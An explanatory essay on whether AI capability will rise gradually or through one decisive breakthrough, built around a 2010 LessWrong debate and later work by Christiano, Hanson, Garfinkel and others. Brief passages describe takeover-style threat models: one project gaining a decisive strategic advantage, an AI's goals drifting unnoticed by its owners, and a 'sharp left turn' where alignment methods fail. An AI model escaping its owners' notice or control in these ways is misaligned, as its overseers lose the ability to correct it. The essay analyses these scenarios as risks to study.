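# Whether machine intelligence improves along a gradual curve or through one decisive breakthrough

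## The question and the 2010 exchange it comes from

People who study the future of artificial intelligence disagree about how it will progress. Some expect many people's small improvements to add up, with machine ability following a curve that can already be sketched from past progress. Others expect an insight or a last missing component to lift a system far above that curve, perhaps very quickly and perhaps under a single group's control. The answer affects how much warning anyone would get before very capable machines exist, and whether many groups would have them at about the same time. The dispute is older than today's AI systems, and much of its vocabulary comes from blogs and forums of the late 2000s.

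Both views appear briefly in the comments under "The Curve of Capability", a post by the programmer Russell Wallace (rwallace) on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. The post went up on 4 November 2010 and has 266 comments, according to GreaterWrong (2010), a mirror of the forum. Wallace claimed that each doubling of resources or effort brings the same gain in capability in every field, from chess programs to rockets to animal brains. He called this the curve of capability and concluded that no AI would suddenly race away from everyone else. He made one exception in all of history, the rise of human beings, which he referred to in his subtitle, "Why our universe has already had its one and only foom".

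"Foom" is forum slang for a very fast, local rise of one AI system far beyond the rest of the world. It became common through a 2008 blog debate that the economist Robin Hanson and the AI risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later collected in a book. The book's foreword uses the word a little more loosely, for AIs that improve their own capabilities very quickly.

Wallace had once believed in foom. He described himself as a researcher in artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning a machine with the broad intellectual ability of a person. While he expected a foom, he worked on "Friendly AI", the project of making such a machine safe. He admitted that part of the attraction was that the theory, if true, made him "a potential superhero". By 2010 he no longer believed in foom, though he said he would still have liked to. He had also given up hope of human-level AI in the near future and was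 building more modest software tools. A commenter called wedrifid told him that his profession gave him no special authority on the point.

### Four comments

One reader objected that Wallace had left out the part that mattered, an understanding of intelligence. The reader meant understanding the general process by which someone who sees a Rubik's cube for the first time, and is told the goal, works out a solution, rather than just knowing how to solve the cube. Presumably the reader thought that whoever understands that process can build it, and that the slow gains of earlier decades would then be a poor guide to what follows.

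Wallace answered that understanding intelligence "is not a binary thing". He argued that it is a complex task like any other, so the curve of capability applies to it too. People understand a little, then with twice the effort they understand somewhat more.

A commenter called JGWeissman then proposed a different yes-or-no fact. Even if understanding comes in degrees, JGWeissman wrote, it is still binary whether people understand intelligence well enough to put it on a computer that "will not need to rely on any much slower human brain" for any part of its thinking. The word "slower" matters because the work can go at machine speed only if no step has to wait for a person. Elsewhere in the thread, Wallace had pointed out that computers already help to design the next computers, and that this has produced steady growth and no explosion. JGWeissman had replied that this was a weak case, because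 the bottleneck was the engineers, who did not get faster every year as the chips did.

Wallace's reply was an analogy. People had once talked about self-replicating factories as all-or-nothing, he wrote. Build a single factory that needs no humans for any aspect of manufacturing, and you have unlimited goods from then on. What industry actually got was "a continuous curve of increasing automation", and by the time our distant descendants can automate the last tiny fraction, it may no longer matter. He finished by saying that his theory was falsifiable and asking whether JGWeissman's was. (The challenge was a fair one for the time. In 2013 Yudkowsky wrote a technical report on the subject, and the forum post that announced it, *New report*, lists among its aims a way of formalizing such theories so that evidence could rule some of them out.)

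The two positions contradict each other less than the tone suggests. A threshold could exist, as JGWeissman asserted, and nothing dramatic might happen when somebody crossed it, as Wallace asserted. Similarly, a country shuts its last coal plant on a specific day, but how far its emissions fall depends on how much of the grid that plant was still supplying. The importance of removing the last human step depends on how much time was still spent waiting for humans just before then, and neither of them said how to find that out.

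They also talked past each other because Wallace was denying several things at once. In the post he treated it as essential to foom that "a small group" accelerates away from the rest of the world. In one comment he said that his target was growth in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before. In another he said there was no reason to expect the road to much better machine reasoning to be "in any way discontinuous". These claims concern who gets ahead, how fast progress is, and whether it is continuous with earlier progress, and evidence for one need not be evidence for the others. Some readers noticed the confusion. A commenter called rabidchicken complained of never having seen a definition of foom anywhere on the site, and another reader thought the word had only ever meant progress too fast for humans to keep up with.

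### Whether progress leaves its earlier trend

The most usable definition of a break with the past comes from *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, a research group that draws evidence about AI from the history of technology, among other sources. The group defines a discontinuity as a single technological advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above the level extrapolated from past progress. The size of the discontinuity is the number of years of past progress that would have produced the same improvement. For example, AI Impacts reads a jump in the 2007 computer chess ratings as a bit over five years of progress at the earlier rate. Progress is continuous when it stays close to the extrapolation.

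Suppose the best parcel-sorting machine handled 100 parcels an hour in 2000, and that this rate rose by ten a year to reach 200 in 2010. Shortly afterwards, a firm releases a machine that handles 280. An increase of 80 parcels an hour would have taken eight years at the old pace, so this is an eight-year discontinuity.

Extrapolating the earlier trend is harder than the arithmetic. The same two figures, 100 in 2000 and 200 in 2010, also fit steady growth of about 7% a year, which would put the new machine slightly less than five years ahead of the trend. In the middle of the decade the two fits differ by only nine parcels an hour, a gap that ordinary noise in the records could hide. AI Impacts says it uses judgment in deciding how to extrapolate. So a claim that AI progress "jumped" always depends on an assumption about the shape of the curve before the jump and a choice of what to measure,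 and people who choose differently can disagree in good faith about the same record.

AI Impacts also sets aside a class of events that bears directly on JGWeissman's argument. When a measure first rises above zero, the jump is infinitely large in years of past progress, because there was no past progress. The number of Xootr scooters in the world went from zero to one on the first day of production, but this hardly mattered because other scooters already existed. "Machines that can do all of their own thinking" is a measure of this kind, since by definition it stays at zero until the first such machine exists. A discontinuity in the interesting sense would be a jump, around the same day, in some broader measure that people had been improving all along, such as how much research gets done for a given sum of money. JGWeissman's yes-or-no fact establishes such a jump only with the additional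 claim that the last human contribution was holding a great deal back.

### Whether progress is fast

Continuous progress can be extremely fast. In the parcel-machine example, a rival industry whose best machine also starts at 100 parcels an hour but doubles its rate every six months would reach 102,400 an hour after five years, without any discontinuity. The industry with the eight-year discontinuity would have reached 280 by then.

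Arguments about the speed of AI progress mostly concern recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work that makes the next AI systems better. The idea goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would go on to design still better ones. The term covers both weak and strong effects. A compiler that helps a programmer write a better compiler is a mild case. In the thread, JGWeissman called chip design a weak case, while Wallace thought it quite strong. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement strong enough for progress to keep accelerating.

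AI Impacts argues that an intelligence explosion would not necessarily be a discontinuity, because each step in the feedback loop would be only a little faster than the one before. If the pace rose far enough and soon enough, though, it would look much like a discontinuity to the people living through it.

The growth that Wallace said he was arguing against is hard to classify as gradual or abrupt. If the first doubling of capability takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on, then any number of doublings will fit within four years. No physical process could keep this up forever, but it might do so for long enough to matter. Someone who had fitted steady exponential growth to the early doublings would see the later ones rise far above the line and report a discontinuity, while someone who had noticed that the doubling time was halving would have expected them. World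 economic output over the past ten thousand years roughly follows this kind of accelerating curve, which is why one historian can call the industrial revolution a break and another can call it a continuation of the same trend.

Takeoff usually means the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, including the resulting changes in the world. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), later proposed judging its speed by world economic output. By his definition, a takeoff is slow if output doubles over a four-year interval that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. In a fast takeoff, output would go from roughly ordinary growth to doubling within a single year, with no four-year doubling completed beforehand.

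"Slow" is a relative term. World output now grows by around 3% a year, a rate at which it takes more than twenty years to double. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19% a year, far above any recorded rate for the world as a whole. Christiano expects AI that is "merely very powerful" to come years before AI that is incredibly powerful. He has said that most people in his field agree that progress will be very rapid once machines reach human level, and he thinks they disagree about what the world will look like before then. He also took part in the 2010 thread, where he assumed that a program able to foom could exist on the computers of the day and said the open question was how likely humans were to stumble upon it.

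His test is useful because people on opposite sides can agree on its result. But it measures AI through the economy, which reacts late. A laboratory could have a startling system for months before it showed up in economic statistics, so a gap in the output figures would not prove that there had been a gap in the research.

### Whether one project gets far ahead

According to Wallace, foom was frightening because a small group would pull away from everyone else. AI Impacts connects this to the first question by listing a decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough for one party to get its way against all the others) among the outcomes that a discontinuity would favour. It adds that such an advantage arguably requires a large discontinuity.

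When progress is fast, a small lead in time can become a large lead in capability, even without a discontinuity. Suppose two projects both improve along smooth curves, with one six months behind the other. If capability doubles every year, the leader's system is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If capability doubles every month, it is 64 times as capable. A company or a government can plausibly keep its work secret for a few months.

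Conversely, even a true discontinuity gives nobody a lead if its discoverer publishes the method and every competent laboratory has it working within a month. Wallace used this point himself, arguing that engineers routinely copy each other's advances, whereas dolphins could not acquire useful genes from apes. How far ahead one project gets therefore depends on secrecy, ease of copying, and who owns the hardware, none of which is shown in a graph of the best system's score over time.

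JGWeissman's threshold matters most on this question. The first project to cross it would work at machine speed while its rivals still waited for their engineers, so a lead of a few weeks might grow instead of closing. But that follows only if humans were still the slow step until then. If machines had gradually taken over the work in every laboratory for years beforehand, the project that removed the last human step would gain very little on the rest. Wallace meant his factory example to show this.

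## The case that capability follows a continuous curve

Wallace reached his conclusion by collecting cases, starting with two memory upgrades to his own computers. In the late 1980s he added half a megabyte to an Amiga 500, a home computer. In 2010 he added 2,048 megabytes to a Dell PC. The later upgrade was about four thousand times larger, yet the two felt about equally useful to him. He thought this was because each had doubled the computer's memory.

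In chip design, according to Wallace, each new generation of computers takes twice as much computing power to design in a given time as the one before. He saw a similar pattern in rocketry, where each step from Robert Goddard's first liquid-fuel rockets to the Apollo programme took orders of magnitude more energy. The labour grew to match, reaching half a million people for Apollo. He added that science as a whole has kept advancing over the past few centuries only because societies have put exponentially more trained people and more powerful tools into it.

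He argued that a programmer can write a noticeably more capable program in two days than in one, and in two years than in one, but nobody could tell a 365-day program from a 366-day one. He then turned to animals. Protozoa fit a minimal learning mechanism into a single cell, the worm *C. elegans* has hundreds of neurons, insects have thousands (though a fruit fly has well over a hundred thousand), and vertebrates have millions and then billions. Each step up required multiplying the number of neurons, not just adding a fixed number. He also listed chess programs, Go programs and nuclear weapons.

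The argument is strongest when it covers all the ingredients of progress together. In the comments, Wallace said that the curve already appears in cases where people are free to improve whatever is easiest at the time. If more data would help an AI project more than faster chips, the developers collect data, and if a better algorithm is within reach, they look for that. A long, steady trend therefore already includes many clever ideas, and anyone who expects the next one to break the trend needs a reason to think it will be much bigger than the earlier ones.

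Wallace thought a decisive breakthrough could happen only if people completely shunned some key area for a long time while everything around it advanced, and then filled the gap. He saw no such gap in AI, because people had worked on "every even slightly promising path". One reader replied that a claim so sweeping needed extraordinary evidence, which Wallace had not given. The reader had a point, because neural networks were a minority interest in AI in 2010 and took over most of the field within a few years. Nobody had shunned them completely, so Wallace's claim holds as he worded it, but they had received far too little effort for their promise.

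His examples also differ a lot in how well they support his case. The memory upgrade example relies on how a computer felt to its owner. The 365-day program fits almost any theory. Even if capability were strictly proportional to working time, an extra day would add only 0.27%, which nobody would notice, while a second year would double the result. The animal series has no measure of capability, so it is hard to say whether the step from worm to insect equals the step from insect to fish. Another reader suspected that Wallace had noticed a couple of cases of diminishing returns and then looked for more. Wallace denied this, saying that he had deliberately chosen fields known for rapid progress and that examples were plentiful. His reply answers the charge of picking slow fields but doesn't provide a measure of capability.

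### Search and bottlenecks

Another complaint was that Wallace applied his rule to AI before explaining why it should hold anywhere. He conceded that he had no rigorous mathematical model and offered a two-part sketch.

The first part was that P probably does not equal NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions it can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nearly all computer scientists believe the classes differ, which would mean that for some problems finding an answer is far harder than checking one, but nobody has proved it.

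To see how this could produce Wallace's curve, suppose that a design involves *n* yes-or-no choices and that the only way to find the best design is to try all 2^n combinations. Thirty choices give about a billion combinations, and thirty-one give about two billion. Doubling the computing power therefore lets a designer handle exactly one more choice, however many the designer could handle before. If capability means the number of choices a designer can get right, every doubling adds the same amount.

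But the P and NP classes are defined by the hardest cases of a problem, and real designers seldom need to solve those. They can exploit structure in the problem, or settle for a design that is merely good. One participant in the thread, who thought that P and NP mattered to the question, acknowledged that a self-improving AI might never have to deal with worst cases. Christiano was so confident that the classes differ that he offered to bet his life against a dollar on it, and he still saw no obstacle to foom there. (He later admitted that this had been overconfident about the mathematics.)

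Wallace's other reason was Amdahl's law, a rule from computer architecture, and it carries more of the weight. Speeding up one part of a job helps only as far as that part's share of the whole. If *p* is the share of the original time that the part took, and *s* is how many times faster it now runs, then

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If calculation accounts for 5 hours of a 100-hour job, *p* is 5%. An infinitely fast computer would remove only those 5 hours, so the whole job could run at most 100/95, or about 1.05, times as fast. If calculation accounts for 95 hours, the limit is 20 times. Approaching that limit is hard, because making the calculation ten times faster speeds up the whole job only 6.9 times, and making it a hundred times faster speeds up the job 16.8 times.

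Wallace brought up the law in reply to a commenter, JoshuaZ, who had offered a counterexample. Cryptographers had challenged the public to split RSA-129, a 129-digit number, into its two prime factors. A classic estimate put the task at around 10^15 years, and JoshuaZ wrote that the figure was still hundreds of years after allowing for steady improvement in chips. A team finished it in 1994, seventeen years after the challenge appeared, and JoshuaZ credited new factoring algorithms. Wallace answered that such an algorithm may transform one computational task, but if that task was only 5% of what somebody was trying to do, even an infinite speedup changes little. He thought this was why the general public had heard of Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, and not of the algorithms.

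A commenter called Jordan, who worked in applied mathematics, said that his field was full of breakthroughs that had sped up the major part of a problem. Wallace replied that the pattern was "fractal", because every such problem is a 5% subgoal of some bigger problem. Jordan objected that one can always invent a bigger problem, but the first problem is still solved, with everything that follows from solving it. He accused Wallace of moving the goalposts.

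Jordan is right about the logic. If Wallace can choose the larger problem after seeing the breakthrough, hardly any algorithm can be a counterexample, though he did say that a practical method for solving NP problems in general would be one. Wallace's claim becomes testable if we choose the job beforehand. If the job is developing better AI systems, *p* is the share of that work that a given advance affects. We can try to measure *p*, and the formula doesn't require it to be small. An advance that affected 5% of the work would not stand out from the trend, as Wallace said, but one that affected 95% could make the whole field progress up to twenty times as fast.

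Amdahl's law also allows for more abrupt gains than Wallace's use of it suggests. If a fraction p of a job is automated and that part becomes infinitely fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − p). Automating half of a job can therefore only double its speed, but the limit is 10 times at 90%, 20 times at 95% and 100 times at 99%. The law supports gradual progress while plenty of slow work remains, but when very little remains, it supports JGWeissman's belief that removing the last human step could matter a great deal.

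### Equal amounts or equal percentages

A commenter, Perplexed, found an ambiguity in the thesis. "The same increase in capability" for each doubling can mean the same amount added each time, or the same percentage. Wallace had just compared his pattern to an old finding from manufacturing, that a firm's costs fall by a certain amount every time it doubles the number of widgets it has made. Another reader remembered the figure as about 20%, which would take a cost of $100 to $80, then $64, then $51. Perplexed pointed out that this is a constant percentage, whereas the post had seemed to describe a constant amount.

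Suppose a system starts with a capability of 100. In one world, each doubling of resources adds 10 points, and in the other, each doubling adds 10%.

| Doublings of resources | Adding 10 points each time | Adding 10% each time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 3 | 130 | 133 |
| 10 | 200 | 259 |
| 20 | 300 | 673 |
| 40 | 500 | 4,526 |

After three doublings of resources, the two columns are hard to tell apart, but after forty they differ by a factor of nine. The middle column is a straight line on a semi-log graph, where the resources axis goes up in multiples and the capability axis in ordinary steps. Its returns diminish severely, and the fortieth doubling adds only 2% to what the system could already do. The right-hand column is a straight line on a log-log graph, where both axes go up in multiples, and the fortieth doubling raises capability by the same percentage as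 the first.

Wallace chose the log-log version. He gave chip design as perhaps the clearest example, with repeated doublings of output for repeated doublings of input, and said he was arguing against growth faster than that. This made his thesis more precise, but his search argument, at least in its simplest form, leads to the semi-log version, because one extra design choice per doubling is a fixed amount. A log-log line can also have any slope. A doubling of resources might multiply capability by 1.1 or by 4, and both give straight lines, but the slope makes a great difference once capability feeds back into resources. JGWeissman added that a curve bending upwards on a log-log graph would refute Wallace even if it were continuous, so Wallace's many arguments in the thread that showed only that progress would be continuous did not establish his theory.

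Several readers criticized Wallace's scales, and chess ratings were the most obvious example. Wallace had written that each doubling of computing power adds roughly the same number of Elo points. The Elo system rates players by their results against each other. A gap of 400 points gives the stronger player odds of 10 to 1 (counting a draw as half a win), and a gap of 800 points gives odds of 100 to 1. The scale is already logarithmic, because adding points multiplies the odds.

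If each doubling of computing power adds 100 Elo points, four doublings make a program a 10-to-1 favourite over its former self, and eight make it a 100-to-1 favourite. This progress forms a straight line on a semi-log graph when skill is measured in Elo points, and on a log-log graph when it is measured in odds. Converting the 100 points to a percentage doesn't settle which scale to use, because Elo has no natural zero. Perplexed made a related point about Go, saying it was unclear whether the right measure of relative skill was the odds of winning, the logarithm of the odds, or the number of handicap stones needed to make a game even.

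Another commenter compared the situation to hearing. A sound with ten times as much energy seems only a bit louder, and people who use a compressed scale like this tend to overlook how large the underlying increases are. Wallace may have been using such a scale when he felt that his two memory upgrades helped him equally.

The objection seriously weakens the idea of a universal curve. If the choice of scale can turn equal amounts into equal percentages, then "the same gain in every field" has no meaning until someone names a scale for every field, and Wallace mostly didn't. The objection weakens the expectation of continuous progress much less. A record with no gaps when measured in Elo points still has none when the points are converted to odds. The conversion only changes how steep the curve looks and what a reader extrapolating by eye would expect next.

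### Gradual progress without a universal curve

The better-known arguments for gradualism don't need a universal law. Robin Hanson's rests on his view that ability comes from a great many separate pieces of knowledge and skill, with no core trick accounting for most of it. He applied this to insects in an interview published as AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. Most of an insect's intelligence, he said, lies in doing many small things robustly in a complicated environment, even though AI researchers might claim that they could already reproduce its core functions. He thought that people could not yet solve all those small problems even if they tried, so having as much computing power as an insect brain was not enough. If intelligence is like that, progress comes from accumulating pieces that are each a small part of the total, which is a reason to expect *p* in Amdahl's law to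 be small.

Hanson has also described the scenario he doubts, in a passage from his book *Age of Em* that Muehlhauser (2016) quotes in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. In this scenario, one AI system with a small supporting team starts with resources that are tiny on a global scale, then finds a big innovation in AI software architecture. *What are reasonable AI fears* (Hanson, 2023) lists the scenario's assumptions. The advance would have to be very lumpy, meaning that it arrives in one large piece. It would also have to improve abilities broadly, and a single project would have to keep it secret for a long time. Hanson wrote that each of these is rare in the history of technology and that the combination is rarer still. With some further assumptions about the AI's goals changing and its owners not noticing, he put the probability of the whole scenario at much less than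 one percent.

Multiplying rarities in this way is persuasive only if they are roughly independent. Three independent features that each occur in one advance out of ten would coincide once in a thousand. But the owner of an advance that was both large and broad would have an unusually strong motive for secrecy, so the true figure would be higher. Hanson's view of insects is open to a different doubt, because engineers may not have to supply the many pieces of an ability one at a time. A good general learning method might pick up thousands of them from experience. The argument therefore also needs the claim that learning methods improve piece by piece.

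Research by AI Impacts supports the historical part of Hanson's case. In its survey of past technologies, the group judged that single advances worth more than about ten years of earlier progress are rare on measures that people care about, and it found the arguments for treating AGI as a special case "uncompelling, but not decisively so". Katja Grace, who had gathered many of those arguments, wrote in *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018) that none of the reasons for expecting a discontinuity seemed very compelling to her. But she thought she was "probably missing things", because so many people who had thought about the subject gave a sudden local takeoff a substantial probability.

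Christiano (2018) starts from incentives in *Takeoff speeds*, published in February of that year. He observes that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. Since an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would itself transform the world, he concludes that the transformation will be well under way before the incredibly intelligent one exists.

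Competition makes progress gradual. Many groups are trying to make AI as useful as they can, trading off generality against speed and cost, and the best trade-offs they can achieve improve a little at a time. One reader of the essay applied this argument to self-improvement. Suppose an AI could reason that it runs on a certain kind of chip and should therefore design a better one. By the time such a system exists, people will already have used every narrower system available to improve those chips, so the easy gains will be gone.

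Wallace had made a similar point in 2010. A commenter, Vladimir Nesov, had described the moment in engineering when all the components finally fit together and a design starts to work. Wallace said that the first working prototype is never dramatically more useful than what came before it, is often less useful, and needs many rounds of improvement. Nesov answered that the improvement would look sudden if one treated the whole period of development as planning and looked only at the finished product. If a project were developed in private, outsiders would see only the finished product.

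Christiano's argument depends on weaker AI systems being useful, and he identified the main disagreement as whether something makes them radically less useful than strong ones. Partial progress is sometimes useless, as when someone has only four digits of a lock's five-digit code. In the discussion of his essay, one commenter suggested that a crucial part of AI might be like this because researchers were using an algorithm of the wrong mathematical class, so a better one would bring an enormous speedup all at once. A defender of the gradual view replied that they knew of no such case with significant economic impact, but that even one would make them more sympathetic to the objection, and that they would change their mind if such cases were common. Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff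 Speeds*.

His gradual future also differs from Wallace's. Both expect a curve without a gap, but they disagree about almost everything else that a person living through it would notice. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes his estimate that even the weaker AI he expects to come first could bring economic growth of, say, 50% a year, which would double the economy in about twenty months. Wallace expected steady exponential improvement at roughly the familiar rate.

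In *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, Ben Garfinkel (2020), then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, distinguished two claims, "sudden emergence" and "explosive aftermath", and found that people who predicted a jump had often argued for one and concluded the other. Under sudden emergence, AI systems have little consequence until a leap produces one that can transform the world. An encyclopedia-style entry, *Sudden emergence*, calls this a discontinuity to AGI rather than from it. An explosive aftermath is a sudden transformation in what such systems can do once AGI exists. Garfinkel considered sudden emergence the less likely of the two. He also argued that an explosive aftermath is less worrying if AGI arrives gradually, because people would probably have time to deal with the risks.

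In an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel described how AI could improve gradually. He suggested imagining a government list of the tasks that people do for pay, with more of them crossed off each year as AI systems learn to do them. Individual systems may also gradually handle a wider range of tasks, work towards more distant goals and need less supervision. He argued that when a system can first do everything a person can, it may already be far better than people at most tasks, and it may exist alongside many other systems that surpassed people in their own areas years earlier.

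This is probably the best reply to JGWeissman's yes-or-no fact, because it explains why crossing the threshold might change little. Machines gain different abilities at different times, so if the last human skill they match is unusually hard for them, they will have surpassed people at the rest long before. The reply would fail if the other skills were useful only with that last one.

Nathan Lambert, who works on training language models, makes the most recent of these arguments in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026). He accepts that AI systems have become central to building their successors but denies that a fast takeoff follows. He writes that a fast takeoff would require the self-improvement loop to be closed, each round to yield bigger gains than the last, and the process to keep running without losing efficiency. He expects friction to break all three conditions, and calls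 what remains "lossy self-improvement".

One source of friction is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. AI agents are good at improving a single measure, such as a model's error on a test set, but this doesn't reliably produce a model that people find more useful. Lambert remembers the excitement about automated methods for finding better model designs during his doctorate, between 2017 and 2022, but they never changed his job. He says that over 90% of the difficulty in the late stages of training is getting the last 1–3% of performance without making the model worse elsewhere. The best researchers are valuable because they can make many ideas work together, which is a different skill from optimising one measure.

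Lambert also argues that extra agents bring diminishing returns, citing Amdahl's law as Wallace did. A researcher gains a lot by moving from writing code by hand to supervising three or four agents, and some people can make good use of thirty or forty. But very few could think of three or four hundred worthwhile tasks a day, and copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions. The remaining bottlenecks are the intuition of the best few researchers and the time it takes to run experiments. Company politics also slows progress, though less, because people will still decide which projects get expensive computing power.

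Lambert's account benefits from describing real work, but much of the friction he describes comes from the current division of labour. A limit on how many tasks a human can hand out disappears once an AI can hand them out equally well. He expects the models to run into the same problem "soon enough", and the similarity between copies is a reason to expect this, but he doesn't measure how quickly the returns fall. Waiting for experiments is a more lasting limit because it would slow a machine researcher as well as a human one.

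He predicts that progress will look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight. But a steady climb in Elo points is linear in points and exponential in odds, so nobody can check the prediction until someone specifies what to plot. His other prediction doesn't depend on the choice of scale. He expects AI to make the industry extremely good at improving what it already has, but doubts that this will produce the new paradigms that some abilities, such as learning continually from experience, may require. If those abilities do require a new idea, it matters a great deal how much one idea can make possible.

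## The case for a single decisive breakthrough

People who expect a breakthrough disagree about what it would be. JGWeissman identified it as the point at which a machine needs no person for any part of its thinking. Others expect it to come from a missing part that makes a whole design work, a property called general intelligence that a system either has or lacks, or a new algorithm that could run immediately on existing computers. Someone can accept any one of these arguments and reject the rest.

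### The last human step

One reader objected to Wallace's chip design example for much the same reason as JGWeissman. The reader wrote that human brains were probably still the slowest step, unless Intel's engineers did nothing except press a "make a new CPU design" button every few months.

A commenter called saturn argued more generally that if even a small part of a process needs serious human reasoning, the whole process stays "anchored" to a human time scale. On this view, the steady growth of chip design, however long it had lasted, was weak evidence about a process with no people in it. The commenter added that once the human bottleneck goes away, nothing guarantees that other bottlenecks will appear in the right places to have the same effect.

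Some participants argued over the main bottleneck in chip design. A commenter called soreff, who worked on chip design software, said its running time was a major bottleneck. If so, faster chips were already speeding up the design of faster chips, and Wallace had a good example. Another commenter, wedrifid, doubted this, arguing that if computing power were the main constraint, a manufacturer could stop selling, say, 30% of its chips, build supercomputers out of them, and improve its designs faster than any competitor. wedrifid concluded that people like soreff were the tighter constraint. A third commenter pointed out that processor clock speeds had recently stopped rising. If chip design depended on those speeds, growth in the number of transistors per chip should have faltered too, and the commenter saw no sign of that.

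Jordan, the applied mathematician, imagined computer copies of human brains that run a thousand times as fast as the originals. If improving chips still took the same amount of thought, a doubling of chip speed that takes people two years would take the copies less than a day. The copies would then run on the faster chips, so each doubling would take half as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings would fit within two days. Jordan called this absurd, and one reason is that somebody still has to manufacture the chips. He meant only that past growth rates are a poor guide once the researchers themselves speed up.

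Wallace answered that something outside the improving part will always be a bottleneck, because knowledge ultimately comes from observing the real world. JGWeissman thought that an AI could surpass people long before it reached that limit, since people don't make observations as fast as physics allows or draw every conclusion their data supports. Wallace returned to his point that people already improve whatever is easiest, so the limit on data already constrains them.

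JGWeissman's argument works if human thought is the main constraint right up to the end and no other constraint is nearly as tight. The second condition is harder to meet, because other constraints, such as the wait for experiments that Lambert described, would remain. A faster thinker might choose better experiments and need fewer of them, but nobody in the thread could say how many fewer. Another participant, magfrump, saw that this is a factual question. One can measure how much time in present research goes to human comprehension and how much to waiting for machines.

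### The part that completes a design

Vladimir Nesov describes a moment when a design "just works, where it didn't before." That moment comes from the way parts combine and doesn't depend on speed or on who does the thinking.

Suppose a job has twenty steps, and a machine must get every one of them right. If it succeeds at each step 90% of the time, it finishes the whole job correctly about 12% of the time. If it succeeds at each step 99% of the time, it finishes correctly about 82% of the time. Making each step a tenth more reliable therefore makes the machine nearly seven times as likely to complete the job. Now suppose the machine does nineteen steps with 99% reliability but can't do the twentieth at all, so it never finishes the job. Learning to do that one step perfectly would raise its success rate from zero to 83%.

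Wallace replies that first prototypes are rarely better than what they replace, which amounts to denying that the missing part works perfectly from the start. If the first version of the twentieth step works one time in ten, the machine finishes the job about 8% of the time, and the rest of the improvement comes from months or years of ordinary debugging. Engineers see this so often that Wallace is right as a general rule, except when the missing part is simple enough to work well at once or the developers perfect it in private.

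People can also do the work of a part that an AI system lacks, which they can't do for an aeroplane with a missing wing. An accountant can check the figures in a report that a program has drafted, so the program is useful years before it can do its own checking. Nesov's argument holds in AI only if present systems lack an ability that people can't supply at a reasonable cost, and if that ability would work well soon after someone invents it.

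One reader thought that computers were already in this position, far ahead in some respects and far behind in others. The first one to acquire "the 'general intelligence' thing" would therefore have a huge advantage, even if it never modified itself. Wallace had used the same mechanism to explain the rise of human beings, which he thought happened when an already highly developed ape gained one missing capability. He denied only that such a gap remained. People were bad at arithmetic and at storing data, he said, but they had computers for that, and he saw no big gap in what people and computers could do together.

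Yudkowsky replied that chimpanzees also lacked nothing they needed for their own way of life. The gap became apparent only when something filled it. So failing to find a gap in today's technology isn't very reassuring, but it isn't evidence of a gap either, and Nesov's argument gives no way to tell which missing part, if any, would matter so much.

### A property that a system has or lacks

In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Thane Ruthenis (2023) proposes general intelligence as the decisive breakthrough. He holds that a system either has it or doesn't, and that any system with it is far more capable than any system without it. He suspects that a belief like this separates Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a fellow pessimist about AI risk, from most AI researchers, though he warns that they may disagree with how he puts it.

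Ruthenis's main analogy comes from the theory of computation. A set of rules for manipulating data is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough time and memory. Turing-complete sets can all imitate one another, but a set that falls just short can't imitate them. Ruthenis thinks human thought is universal in a similar way. People can form an idea of any mathematical object, and they can treat many objects as one and reason about the whole by its own rules. For example, a long series of chess moves becomes a strategy, and a mass of traders becomes a market. He argues that any agent living in a world too big to represent fully in its mind needs this ability, because it can't know beforehand how things will behave at the next level of description.

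Ruthenis doesn't think large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots, have this ability. If a prompt states that a made-up word equals −1 and asks for the sum of 3 and that word, a model will answer 2. Ruthenis suggests that the model has a ready-made template for variables and puts the new word into it. He thinks it does everything this way, with templates stacked up to the level of "do mathematical reasoning", and that it can't create new templates while it runs. He admits that this is hard to check from outside, because a new game that a model plays well may resemble games it has already seen. In 2023 he counted the lack of scientific breakthroughs by language models as some evidence for his view, so any breakthroughs they have made since then count against it.

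Ruthenis allows for a delay between the appearance of the property and the rise in performance. The general part of the system may have little computing power at first, and older habits may override it most of the time. He notes that modern humans hunted and gathered for thousands of years before they started civilization. But he fears that the delay would be very short in AI, perhaps a few steps of a single training run, because developers already give their models far more computing power and training than a minimal general intelligence would need.

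He compares the change to grokking, in which a neural network gradually builds up internal machinery and then becomes sharply better at a task once the machinery is complete. He sees the "sharp left turn" as the most extreme case. This is Soares's phrase for the point at which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields while the methods that had kept it aligned stop working.

One reader of the essay objected that Turing-completeness is a poor precedent for a late and dramatic threshold. Very simple systems are Turing-complete, including Rule 110, a row of cells that switch on and off according to the state of their immediate neighbours, and there is no further threshold above Turing-completeness. If general intelligence is like that, AI may have crossed the line long ago, possibly with the neural networks of 1995, without anything dramatic following. The reader added that people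 once thought logic, planning, strategy games, language and art each required a core of general intelligence, but engineers then built systems that could do them without one.

The reader also asked Ruthenis what he would expect to see if there were no sharp threshold. He said he would expect some animals to be incomprehensible to us. Octopuses, for example, might carry out plans that worked for reasons no human could follow. In fact, people always seem able to figure out how an animal's plans succeed. This is some evidence that human thought is unusually universal, but it isn't evidence about the point in dispute, which is how a machine's performance changes as the machine approaches universality.

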